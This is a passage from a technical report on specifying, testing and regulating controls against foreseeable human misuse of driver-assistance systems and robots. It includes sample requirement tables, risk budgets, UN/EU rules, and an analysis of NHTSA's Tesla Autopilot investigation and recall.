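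A precise requirement can still be a bad one. The repaired alarm would never sound for a driver who looks away for 2.9 seconds at a time. But a reviewer can find that flaw by reading the requirement, which would be impossible if it only used the phrase "stays attentive."

Countries are trying to clarify a vague term in the UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026. The rules refer to a user who is "suitably engaged" when taking over the driving, and one sign of this is looking at "a driving task relevant area." GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes an April proposal that lists these areas as the windshield, side windows, mirrors and instruments. It adds that one area may be enough in some situations, so looking at the speedometer might count.

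In September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed two further conditions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The user would have to be physically able to reach and operate the controls, and would have to have responded appropriately to the handover. These are improvements, but a tester would also need to know how long the look must last.

### Specimen one: inattention in a partially automated car

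The numbers in both specimens are illustrative, and a maker would have to justify its own. The first specimen is for a Level 2 car that allows hands-free driving on highways.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Misuse | The driver stops watching the road while the car steers. |
| Signal | The eyes point away from the road and mirrors, the eyes are shut, or a phone is in the line of sight. |
| Threshold | 3 seconds without a break, or 10 seconds in any 30. A look back counts only after 2 seconds, and it silences the alarm without clearing the total. |
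| Time allowed | After the threshold: alarm within 0.5 seconds, stronger alarm at 3, order to take over at 6, start of the stop at 11. |
| Response | The stronger alarm adds vibration. From the order to take over, the car slows at 1 m/s². It then stops, in a slower lane or on the shoulder if it can get there safely. Three stronger alarms in an hour end hands-free driving for the day. |
| Default | The monitor is on whenever the car steers, and no menu can turn it off. |
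| Override | The driver can always brake or steer. The accelerator works only up to 10 km/h above the speed limit. |
| Sensor failure | If the camera loses the eyes for 5 seconds, the car asks for hands on the wheel. If none arrive within 5 more, it gives the order to take over. |
| Resistance to defeat | A covered camera, or a face that does not blink for 60 seconds, counts as a sensor failure. The car runs only signed monitoring software. |
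| Integrity level | ASIL B for the timer, the alarms and the command to stop. Separately, the monitor detects at least 95% of lapses and gives at most one false alarm in 10 hours. |
| Test | On a closed track, by day and by night, drivers follow four scripts: one long look away, repeated looks of 2.5 seconds with 0.5 seconds between them, a phone at the top of the wheel, and a covered camera. The car must meet every deadline in 59 runs of each. Reviewers count false alarms over 500 hours of ordinary driving. |

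If a driver at 130 km/h looks away from the road and never looks back, this car stops after about 614 meters, assuming final braking at 4 m/s². A car that acted at the latest times Regulation 171 allows would take 813 meters. Starting the stop four seconds sooner saves 144 of the 199 meters, and slowing down beforehand saves the rest.

The test uses 59 runs because a monitor that detects only 95% of lapses would pass all 59 less than one time in 20. This holds only if the runs are independent. If one driver does all 59, the test mostly shows that the camera works for that driver's face.

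### Specimen two: a warehouse robot in a public space

The second sample requirement is for the box-moving robot in the earlier table of misuses, which its manager sends onto a shop floor. The robot travels at up to 1.5 m/s.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Staff send or carry the robot into an area open to the public. |
| Signal | The robot nears the edge of its approved map, or loses the coded radio signal from a transmitter in the warehouse. |
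| Threshold | 1.5 meters from the edge, or 0.5 seconds without a valid signal. |
| Time allowed | Braking begins within 0.3 seconds. |
| Response | The robot stops, lowers its load, folds its arm and alerts the supervisor. Staff can then drive it back at 0.3 m/s with a hold-to-run switch. |
| Default | The robot arrives without a map and does not run until an engineer loads one. |
| Override | Anyone can stop the robot. Only an engineer who has assessed the new area can extend the map. |
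| Sensor failure | If the robot loses its position, it responds as it would at the edge of the map. |
| Resistance to defeat | The map and the transmitter carry the code of one site. The robot rejects unsigned maps and stops if the transmitter is not where the map shows it. |
| Integrity level | PL d for braking and for the stop after a lost signal. The map software earns no safety credit. |
| Test | With its heaviest load, the robot drives at the edge 20 times from different angles. Testers also unplug the transmitter, restart the robot in another building and load a copied map. The robot must never cross the edge or start outside it. |

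The 1.5 meters come from the geofence formula, as the sum of the 0.45 meters the robot travels before it brakes, the 0.75 meters it travels while braking at 1.5 m/s², and a possible position error of 0.3 meters.

This robot runs only while it receives a radio signal from a transmitter, so it stops if the transmitter breaks. A marker at each door could stop the robot instead, but a broken marker would let it out, and a robot that arrives at the shop in a van would never pass one. Radio passes through walls and open doors, so the robot has to rely on its map for the last few meters.

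If the shop has a good reason to want the robot, it needs a new risk assessment, with contact limits suited to people whose faces are level with the arm, and probably a higher integrity level.

### What an integrity level covers

Machine builders commonly grade safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, under ISO 13849, or by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from IEC 61508. Both correspond to a rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave people without the protection:

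| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, under ISO 26262. The target for random hardware failures is fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and fewer than 10⁻⁷ at B and C. Software does not wear out, and its faults come from mistakes in specifying or writing it, so all three scales also require more rigorous development and testing at higher levels.

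Misapplication can raise the performance level (PL) a machine needs. The usual method in ISO 13849 sets this level according to how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it. Where injury would be serious and exposure is frequent, the machine needs PL d if people can get out of the way and PL e if they hardly can. Brakes that meet PL d are therefore enough in a warehouse, where workers can usually step aside, but a shop needs PL e because a toddler can't.

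ASIL depends in a similar way on severity, exposure and how easily the driver or others could control the situation. A potentially fatal steering fault on a highway rates ASIL D if drivers can hardly control it, but only B if almost all of them can. An engineer who assumes an attentive driver may therefore set the ASIL too low for a system whose drivers often look away.

None of these levels measures whether a system judges people correctly. In San Antonio, the software could rate the driver attentive without any fault in the driver camera. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) explains that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe."

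A control's wrong judgments can matter far more than its failures. Suppose a driver camera just meets PL d, with one dangerous failure per million hours, and each failure goes unnoticed for 500 hours. The camera is then out of action 0.05% of the time. If it misses 10% of lapses while working, it misses about 200 times as many lapses through wrong judgments as through failures. Raising the camera to PL e would hardly change the total number of missed lapses. This is why the first specimen has separate targets for detection and false alarms.

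### A risk budget

A risk budget estimates how much harm will remain once the control is in place. With illustrative figures for a partially automated car, it works like this:

1. Drivers misuse the system once per 1,000 hours.
2. Without a control, one misuse in 500 ends in a crash. That makes 2 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour.
3. The control detects 90% of misuses, and its response is effective in 95% of those. It therefore prevents 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the crashes.
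4. The remaining 14.5% comes to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour.

Suppose that 20% of users disable the control. They crash at the full rate and everyone else at the reduced one, so the average is 0.2 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.8 × 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, more than double the reduced rate. For a million cars that each use the system for 300 hours a year, crashes would rise from 87 to 190 a year, compared with 600 if there were no control.

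The budget can also show which improvement is worth most:

| Situation | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|
| Nobody disables the control | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20% disable it | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20% disable it, and detection improves from 90% to 99% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10% disable it, with detection still at 90% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20% disable it, and they misuse the system three times as often as the others | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

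Halving the number of people who disable the control does more good than cutting missed detections by 90%. The last row, which keeps the average at one misuse per 1,000 hours, is probably the most realistic, since people who want to read or sleep have the strongest motive to disable the monitor.

A team can also work backward from a target. To get below 2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, the control has to prevent more than 90% of the crashes across all cars. If 10% of drivers disable it, even a perfect control would miss that target.

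The entries for effective responses and for crashes caused by the control are easy to get wrong. A response is effective only if it prevents the crash, so the San Antonio driver's look back at the road after an alert doesn't count. If the control wrongly stops the car once per 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops leads to a crash, it adds 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, about a third of the original 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

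### What current rules demand

Several laws and standards require makers to deal with misuse, but few of them supply the numbers:

| Rule | Covers | Main demand on misuse | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving without constant supervision | Check that a user who may have to take over is able to | From January 30, 2027, unless too many countries object |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same | The same | Once a country puts it into national law |
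| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including most robots | Assess foreseeable misuse and design against it | From January 20, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Among others, AI that serves as a safety component of certain products | Assess and reduce risks under foreseeable misuse | From August 2, 2028, for AI in products |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Include foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment | Voluntary |
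| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | The same | Voluntary |

Level 2 cars come under Regulation 171, in force since September 2024.

The two UN texts have much the same content but follow different legal routes. Regulation 185 lets national authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognize each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date for the rules within about a month of the June vote. But a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, and more than a fifth of them would have to object to stop it.

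The United States takes part only in the second route. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start putting the global regulation into its own law, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that both texts distinguish systems that need a "fallback user," who must take over on request, from systems that don't. If a fallback user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition," the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. The draft global regulation required the car to keep checking that the fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated." The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the principle but objected that the draft did not define either term clearly enough.

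The rules still have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a British paper from September, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching way to assess them. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC also want the car to strengthen its warnings if the user is slow to take over, and to switch off any film it is showing when the handover begins. Official guidance on interpreting the rules is due for adoption in March 2027, after Regulation 185 is expected to take effect.

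The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. The instructions must warn against misuses that experience has shown to occur. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behavior, though makers might dispute whether that includes a model that stops learning before it is sold.

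Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's duties. But a substantial modification has to involve a physical or digital change, so a shop that borrows a robot from its warehouse without altering it might not count as having modified it. The maker's own requirement has to cover that case.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks that may arise under foreseeable misuse and to design human oversight with those risks in mind. Providers must also declare how accurate the system is, which fills part of the gap that integrity levels leave.

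The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from the European transport partnership ERTICO, lists the law's entry into force among its related news. Lawmakers argued over whether machines should meet the AI Act's duties directly or through the Machinery Regulation, so a robot maker should check the amended text of both.

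*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes many components of self-driving cars as high-risk under the Act. But most of the duties apply to road vehicles only once the EU writes them into its vehicle legislation.

Following an ISO robot standard is voluntary, but it is often the easiest way to show that a machine complies with the law. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 states its functional safety requirements more explicitly than the previous edition. ISO 13482 covers robots that do household tasks, assist people's movements or carry people. It excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h.

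A performing humanoid fits neither standard well. ISO 10218 excludes robots that serve the public, and a martial-arts show isn't really personal care. The robot's maker has to rely on ISO 12100 and write most of the requirements from scratch.

### Prescribed thresholds or a safety case

Regulation 171 prescribes the same threshold for every maker, a limit of five seconds before the first request to look at the road. The alternative is a safety case, in which the maker argues from evidence that its system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the new UN rules emphasize the safety case over any single measure of performance. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according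 to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

A safety case for the first specimen might claim that inattention causes fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, with the risk budget as the argument. The evidence would include fleet records of how often drivers look away, track tests of the monitor, and logs of how many drivers have disabled it. A critic could then challenge a particular number.

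A threshold is quicker to check, and a maker that misses it can't argue that it complied. But makers may design only to meet the threshold and neglect misuse that falls just short of it, such as a driver's repeated short glances away from the road. Thresholds also can't be used where nobody has set one, as with a humanoid robot's kick.

The carmakers' objections to the safety case are partly fair. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft UN rules require makers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without indicating how many are enough. It also argues that nobody can yet measure whether a car drives as well as "a competent and careful human driver," and that no country has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the rules call for. The shortage of expertise is harder to fix, but a dated list of misuses, with a reason for each one left without a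 control, would answer the first objection reasonably well, because a reviewer could check it for missing known misuses.

Consumer Reports (2026) warns that because makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, a safety case without independent assessment could become a "documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides whether its car is safe enough. NHTSA is taking comments until July 31, 2027, on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, but because it is voluntary, the guidance would not settle who reviews them.

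Regulators can combine the two approaches. In June 2026, Beijing Daily reported that China's planned mandatory standard for automated driving adds uniform test scenarios and fuller provisions on training users to prevent misuse to the UN's methods. For well-understood misuses, a sensible standard would set thresholds, such as how long a driver may look away and how long a look back at the road must last. It would leave the rest to a safety case.

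The Alliance wants makers to be allowed to use their own staff as reviewers, provided the reviewers are separate enough from the developers. Insiders may well be the best people to check the engineering. But an outsider should check the assumptions about how people will behave, because a maker that assumes 5% of drivers will disable the monitor, instead of 20%, lowers its predicted crash rate by about 40% without changing the car.

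## Testing a control before sale and correcting it in service

Whether 5% or 20% of drivers will disable a monitor is a question about people, so a maker cannot answer it by testing the car alone. People are awkward test subjects. They behave better with an engineer in the passenger seat, and over a month they learn which alarms they can ignore. No single method gets around both problems, so a maker has to combine several:

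| Method | What it is good for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Comparing many versions of an alarm or a stop | The simulated driver does what the programmer assumed |
| Driving simulator | Seeing how people react to a hazard too dangerous to stage | Nobody can get hurt, and the volunteers know it |
| Staged misuse on a track | Checking that the system detects the misuse and responds in time | The test driver knows what is coming |
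| Attempts at defeat | Measuring how much trouble it takes to get around the control | Testers may give up sooner than a commuter who wants to sleep |
| Trial of a month or more | Seeing what people do once they are used to the system | Volunteers may be more careful than buyers |

### Simulating the driver

Simulation should come first because it costs little. Suppose a car is doing 70 mph toward a stopped vehicle, and its driver has looked down and will look up only when an alarm sounds. If the driver then needs 1.5 seconds to start braking and the car slows at 7 m/s², braking takes 70 meters, which the car would cover in 2.2 seconds at its original speed. The alarm therefore has to sound at least 3.7 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle at 70 mph.

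If the alarm sounds after three seconds of looking away, it prevents the crash only when the driver looked down at least 6.7 seconds before the car would have hit. A driver who looked down six seconds before impact still crashes, at about 40 mph. Even an instant alarm comes too late for someone who looks down three seconds before impact, so those cases need emergency braking.

A real simulation repeats this calculation thousands of times with different speeds, glances and reaction times. The reaction time is its weakest input. If drivers need 2.5 seconds to react instead of 1.5, the result rises from 6.7 seconds to 7.7, and only experiments with people can establish which reaction time is right.

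### Putting people in a simulator

Including people in a test can change its result, as it did in Kang, Kim and colleagues' study of emergency braking. Simulator tests can measure how late people brake when they expect the car to brake for them, but not how many owners will come to expect this, because the researchers set up the situation.

In *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, Patel and Jung mainly describe a procedure for turning a misuse scenario into test requirements, and then into criteria for judging whether a countermeasure works. This is useful to a team that has a list of misuses but doesn't know how to test them, though it is not evidence that any particular countermeasure prevents crashes.

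A simulator study of misuse also has to give people a reason to misbehave. Researchers might pay volunteers a small sum for each text message they answer, and wait until afterward to tell them the study is about attention. Each volunteer can be fully surprised only once, because anyone who has come upon a stopped truck will watch for the next one. If half the drivers crash without the control and a quarter crash with it, the study needs about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

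Regulators could ask for this kind of evidence before a car goes on sale. TNO's 2025 proposals for type approval, by Van der Ploeg and colleagues, apply ISO 21448 to a car's human-machine interface (its displays, warnings and controls). The interface is a sensible place to look for mode confusion, which an inspector who tests only the sensors and brakes would miss. But approval tests are short, and the participants are new to the car.

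### Staging the misuse

On a track, a professional driver can read a phone, let go of the wheel or pretend to sleep while the car approaches a soft dummy vehicle, with a colleague ready at a second brake pedal. Because the driver knows the script, this tests only the system's reaction. The scripts should include behavior that falls just short of each threshold, because real drivers will gradually adopt whatever behavior the system allows.

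Robots need the same tests, with dummies in place of people. For a humanoid whose kick lasts one second, testers could push a child-sized dummy over the line at ten points in the kick, a tenth of a second apart. The robot may stop safely if the dummy crosses at the start of the kick but fall over if it crosses halfway through, which a single test would probably miss.

To test how easily a control can be defeated, the maker should hand the product to people who had no part in the design, because the engineers who designed the control tend to try the tricks they have already blocked. The testers should also want what real users want, so a robot cell should be tested by production workers with a target to meet. The maker gives them a budget and a deadline, such as $200 and a weekend, and records how long each success took, what it cost and what skill it needed. Any control can be defeated with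 enough effort, so a reasonable pass mark is that no tester gets around it with ordinary household objects and that the system detects any defeat that does succeed.

### Trials long enough for habits

In a study by IIHS and MIT, Tesla drivers formed habits over a month that an afternoon's test would have missed. A trial should therefore run for at least a month. The maker should assign drivers at random to the new control or the old one, because otherwise the two groups will differ in more than the control.

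The number of drivers in a trial matters more than the number of miles. Suppose drivers average 10 long looks away per hour, with a standard deviation of six between drivers. The trial then needs about 63 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three per hour. Following 14 drivers for a year would provide a lot of information about those drivers but little about others.

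Deaths and serious crashes are too rare for a trial of this size to measure, so the maker finds out about them only after selling the product. The best-documented example is Tesla's Autopilot.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

In August 2021, NHTSA began to investigate 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the investigation in June 2022, under the number EA22002, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary, the agency set 489 of them aside, for example because there were too few data or another vehicle was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

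- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road and left the roadway.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted off the road.

Investigators had better evidence for the earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that they had data logs, crash recorder data and video from the cars' cameras for 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the 510 crashes of the following year, they relied mostly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

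In the better-documented set there were 143 frontal crashes, and the investigators could work out for 109 of them how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, or 54%. The share would still be 41% if the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all 34 crashes that the investigators could not time. In 82% of the 135 incidents where they could tell what the driver did, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

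One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y traveling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

The agency found that these drivers crashed even though they met Tesla's pre-recall criteria for engagement, much as the San Antonio driver had met the criteria of Ford's monitor.

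### What the crash review could not show

NHTSA picked these crashes because Autopilot was reportedly on, so the review cannot show that drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it. People driving manually also hit stopped vehicles that were in plain view.

Tesla's cars report some crashes over the cellular network, while most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned rely on customers to report them. Tesla could also object, then, that it looks worse than its competitors because it hears about more crashes. NHTSA accepted that reporting differs but concluded that this did not fully explain the gap. It looked at how each crash happened and how the systems were designed instead of simply comparing counts.

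The comparison of designs is the stronger part of the case. In NHTSA's tests, Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and it switched off its own steering if they persisted. Other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. A driver who wanted to keep Autopilot on therefore had a reason not to steer. The same design may help explain the accidental switch-offs. In 43 of the 55 such crashes in the better-documented set, the driver's input overrode the steering less than five seconds before the crash.

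NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak driver monitoring with such a capable system. A less capable system might have needed less monitoring, since its drivers would have had to keep steering.

### The recall and Tesla's position

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly all its cars on US roads. The filing describes the defect as a weakness in the controls, which "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse." Makers do not usually concede this. The recall is a good example of foreseeable misuse because nothing in the cars had broken.

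Tesla conceded little else. It wrote that it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis." It maintained that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion," which is true of the wording of the defect but leaves out the disagreement about the evidence.

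Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter of questions to Tesla, sets out its five parts:

| Problem | What Tesla changed | Apparent weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of which functions are on | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever. Overriding the steering then also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. | Off by default on cars already sold |
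| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works there |
| Drivers stop attending as soon as it is on | Closer monitoring just after the driver switches it on | Tesla later changed how sensitive this is |
| Drivers stop attending later | A one-week suspension after three or five "strikeouts," depending on whether the cabin camera is available | Many lapses have to come first |
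| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | A driver looking at a phone doesn't see the screen |

A strikeout forces Autopilot off and generally takes three strikes, each of which follows an escalated alert or frequent warnings. At three strikes per strikeout, a driver could get eight strikes, or 14 in some cars, without a suspension.

By the three-step method, this remedy is modest, because all five parts warn, monitor or penalize the driver. None of them caps the speed or keeps Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, such as the one in Warrenton, although Tesla wrote in the same filing that it designed the feature for controlled-access highways. Tesla's choice is understandable, since it had to change two million cars remotely. But software can also block a function by location, so cost does not explain why Tesla only tightened the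 checks.

### Twenty more crashes

NHTSA closed the investigation on April 25, 2024, and on the same day opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update. They fell into the same three groups as before:

| Type of crash | Before the recall | Cars with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
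| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions are almost identical. If the one-pull setting had ended accidental switch-offs, the proportion in the last row should have fallen. However, with only 20 crashes, the similarity could easily be due to chance.

The 20 crashes after the recall show that the remedy did not end the problem, but they don't prove that it failed. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in these three groups in the last year of the original review, or about 17 a month, compared with fewer than five a month in the four and a half months after the recall. The lower rate doesn't prove that the remedy worked either, because the later count was preliminary, the update took months to reach every car, and nobody outside Tesla could tell whether people were using Autopilot as much as before.

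NHTSA's tests gave it a better reason for concern. Staff at its Vehicle Research and Test Center covered the cabin camera in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began. This result is preliminary and doesn't cover cars with a working camera, in which the update may have helped. Even so, a maker should run the same test before releasing such a fix.

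The one-pull setting also concerned the agency. Owners of cars already on the road had to find it in a menu and switch it on, and the drivers most likely to look for it are probably those who already worry about mode confusion. Owners could switch it off just as easily, and the test center found that they could do so while driving. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the notice that opened the query, lists this reversibility among the reasons for doubting the remedy.

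### Where the recall query stands

NHTSA gave Tesla until July 1, 2024, to answer 17 sets of questions, with penalties of up to $27,168 a day for failing to respond properly. It asked, for instance, whether Tesla had tested each part of the remedy on people and predicted how many crashes each part would prevent. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) moved the deadline for seven of the sets to August 28, including those on all five parts of the remedy. The memo cited a change in the agency's system for uploading documents.

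NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since then, more than two and a half years after it opened the query. In September 2026, according to Claims Journal, Congressman Krishnamoorthi was still asking whether the agency had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to interfere with it.

Tesla has meanwhile installed the update on almost all the recalled cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by the end of 2025. This shows only that the cars have the software, whereas in a recall that replaces a faulty part, such a high rate would mean the problem was largely fixed. A car apparently counts as remedied even if its owner has never switched on the one-pull setting.

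### How to tell whether a remedy works

The right measure is crashes per mile driven with the system on. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage needed to calculate this, broken down for each week after the recall: Autopilot on with the remedy, Autopilot on without it, and Autopilot off. The comparison between the first two matters most because both groups drive in the same weeks, so bad weather or a holiday affects them alike, unlike in a comparison between this year and last.

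Comparing cars that have an update with cars still waiting for it is not entirely fair, because some of the late cars sit in garages with poor reception and others belong to people who put off installing updates. A maker could solve this by releasing the update in random order. Large releases are gradual anyway, so this would not require withholding a safety fix from some drivers just to run an experiment. At the end of March 2024, more than 209,000 of the recalled Teslas still did not have the remedy. Choosing at random which cars waited would not have lengthened the average wait.

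Even a fair comparison takes time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% drop in crashes, with equal mileage in both groups, a maker needs to record about 150 crashes in cars without the remedy and 105 in cars with it. At the earlier pace of 17 relevant crashes a month across all the cars, that would take nearly a year and a half. Detecting a remedy that halved the number of crashes would take about six months. In the meantime, the maker can track something more frequent, such as how long drivers look away from the road, as long as the system does not reward drivers for faking attention.

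Other changes to a car can make it hard to tell whether a recall remedy worked. Tesla also released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turning lanes but left both out of the recall, and NHTSA asked why. If crashes on wet roads fell after the recall, the drop might be due to the wet-road update rather than the remedy. To learn which change worked, a maker should record when each car received each one.

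Suspending drivers from Autopilot can lower the crash rate with Autopilot on without making the roads safer. Suppose that 5% of drivers crash ten times as often as everyone else while using Autopilot, and the remedy suspends all of them from using it. The crash rate with Autopilot on falls by 31%, although no driver has become more attentive. If the suspended drivers crash just as often when they drive manually, the roads are no safer. The maker therefore has to count crashes with Autopilot off as well, and compare all driving in cars with the remedy against all driving in cars without it.

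Waymo finished updating its driverless cars on November 17, 2025, to stop them from passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after that date, so the update did not fix the fault. NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026. But nobody can tell from the number of incidents whether the cars got better or worse at stopping without knowing how often they met a stopped school bus before and after the update.

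### What missing crashes do to the figures

Tesla does not learn of every crash. Its cars report a crash only if they have a cellular connection and the antenna survives, and usually only if an airbag or similar safety device deploys. NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. Comparing Tesla's count with a national count of police-reported crashes would therefore make Teslas look more than five times safer than other cars, even if they crashed equally often.

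Unreported crashes matter less when the same share goes unreported among cars with and without a remedy, since the ratio between the two crash counts stays the same. The shares can differ, though, because cars with poor reception get updates late and also fail to report crashes. Suppose that over the same distance, cars without the remedy have 10 crashes and cars with it have 7, but the maker hears of 60% of the first group's crashes and 90% of the second's. It will count 6 and 6.3 and conclude that the remedy does nothing, although it prevents nearly a third of crashes.

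The opposite error is also possible. If a remedy gets drivers to brake a little earlier, some crashes will become too gentle to fire an airbag and will no longer appear in the records. The maker will believe it has prevented these crashes when it has only made them milder, which is still worthwhile.

Late crash reports make a recall look more effective than it was, because the most recent months are still missing some crashes. According to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*, NHTSA has investigated Tesla for repeated delays in reporting these crashes under a 2021 federal order. Anyone comparing crashes before and after a recall should leave out the latest few months until the late reports have had time to arrive.

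### What to record and report

The NTSB's concern about data recording after the BlueCruise crashes applies to Tesla's cars as well. The gaps in these cases point to what a car should record:

- the miles driven with each function on and off, by type of road
- the software version and the state of every optional safety setting
- the driver's gaze, the alerts and the use of the controls for at least the last 30 seconds before a crash
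- whether anything was blocking the driver camera
- any sudden impact, whether or not an airbag fires

The Mach-E's six seconds of gaze data are too few to reveal a pattern of repeated glances at a screen. NHTSA uses a longer window, counting a crash as involving Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. If it counted only crashes in which the system was still on at impact, a maker could leave out most of those in which the driver had just switched the steering off by accident.

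The new UN rules on automated driving require makers to monitor how their vehicles perform after sale and report safety problems to the authorities. This is better than approving a vehicle once and never checking it again, but the rules cover only systems that drive without constant supervision, so they don't apply to Autopilot or BlueCruise. Authorities that receive the reports should also require mileage. Without it, they would have a list of incidents but no way to calculate an incident rate, as NHTSA did in April 2024.

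Robot makers can use the same method with operating hours in place of miles. A warehouse operator that changes its restart procedure to stop workers from reaching under a moving arm should compare protective stops per 1,000 hours at sites with the new procedure and sites without it. It also needs to check by another means, such as occasional video, that workers are not bypassing the scanner.
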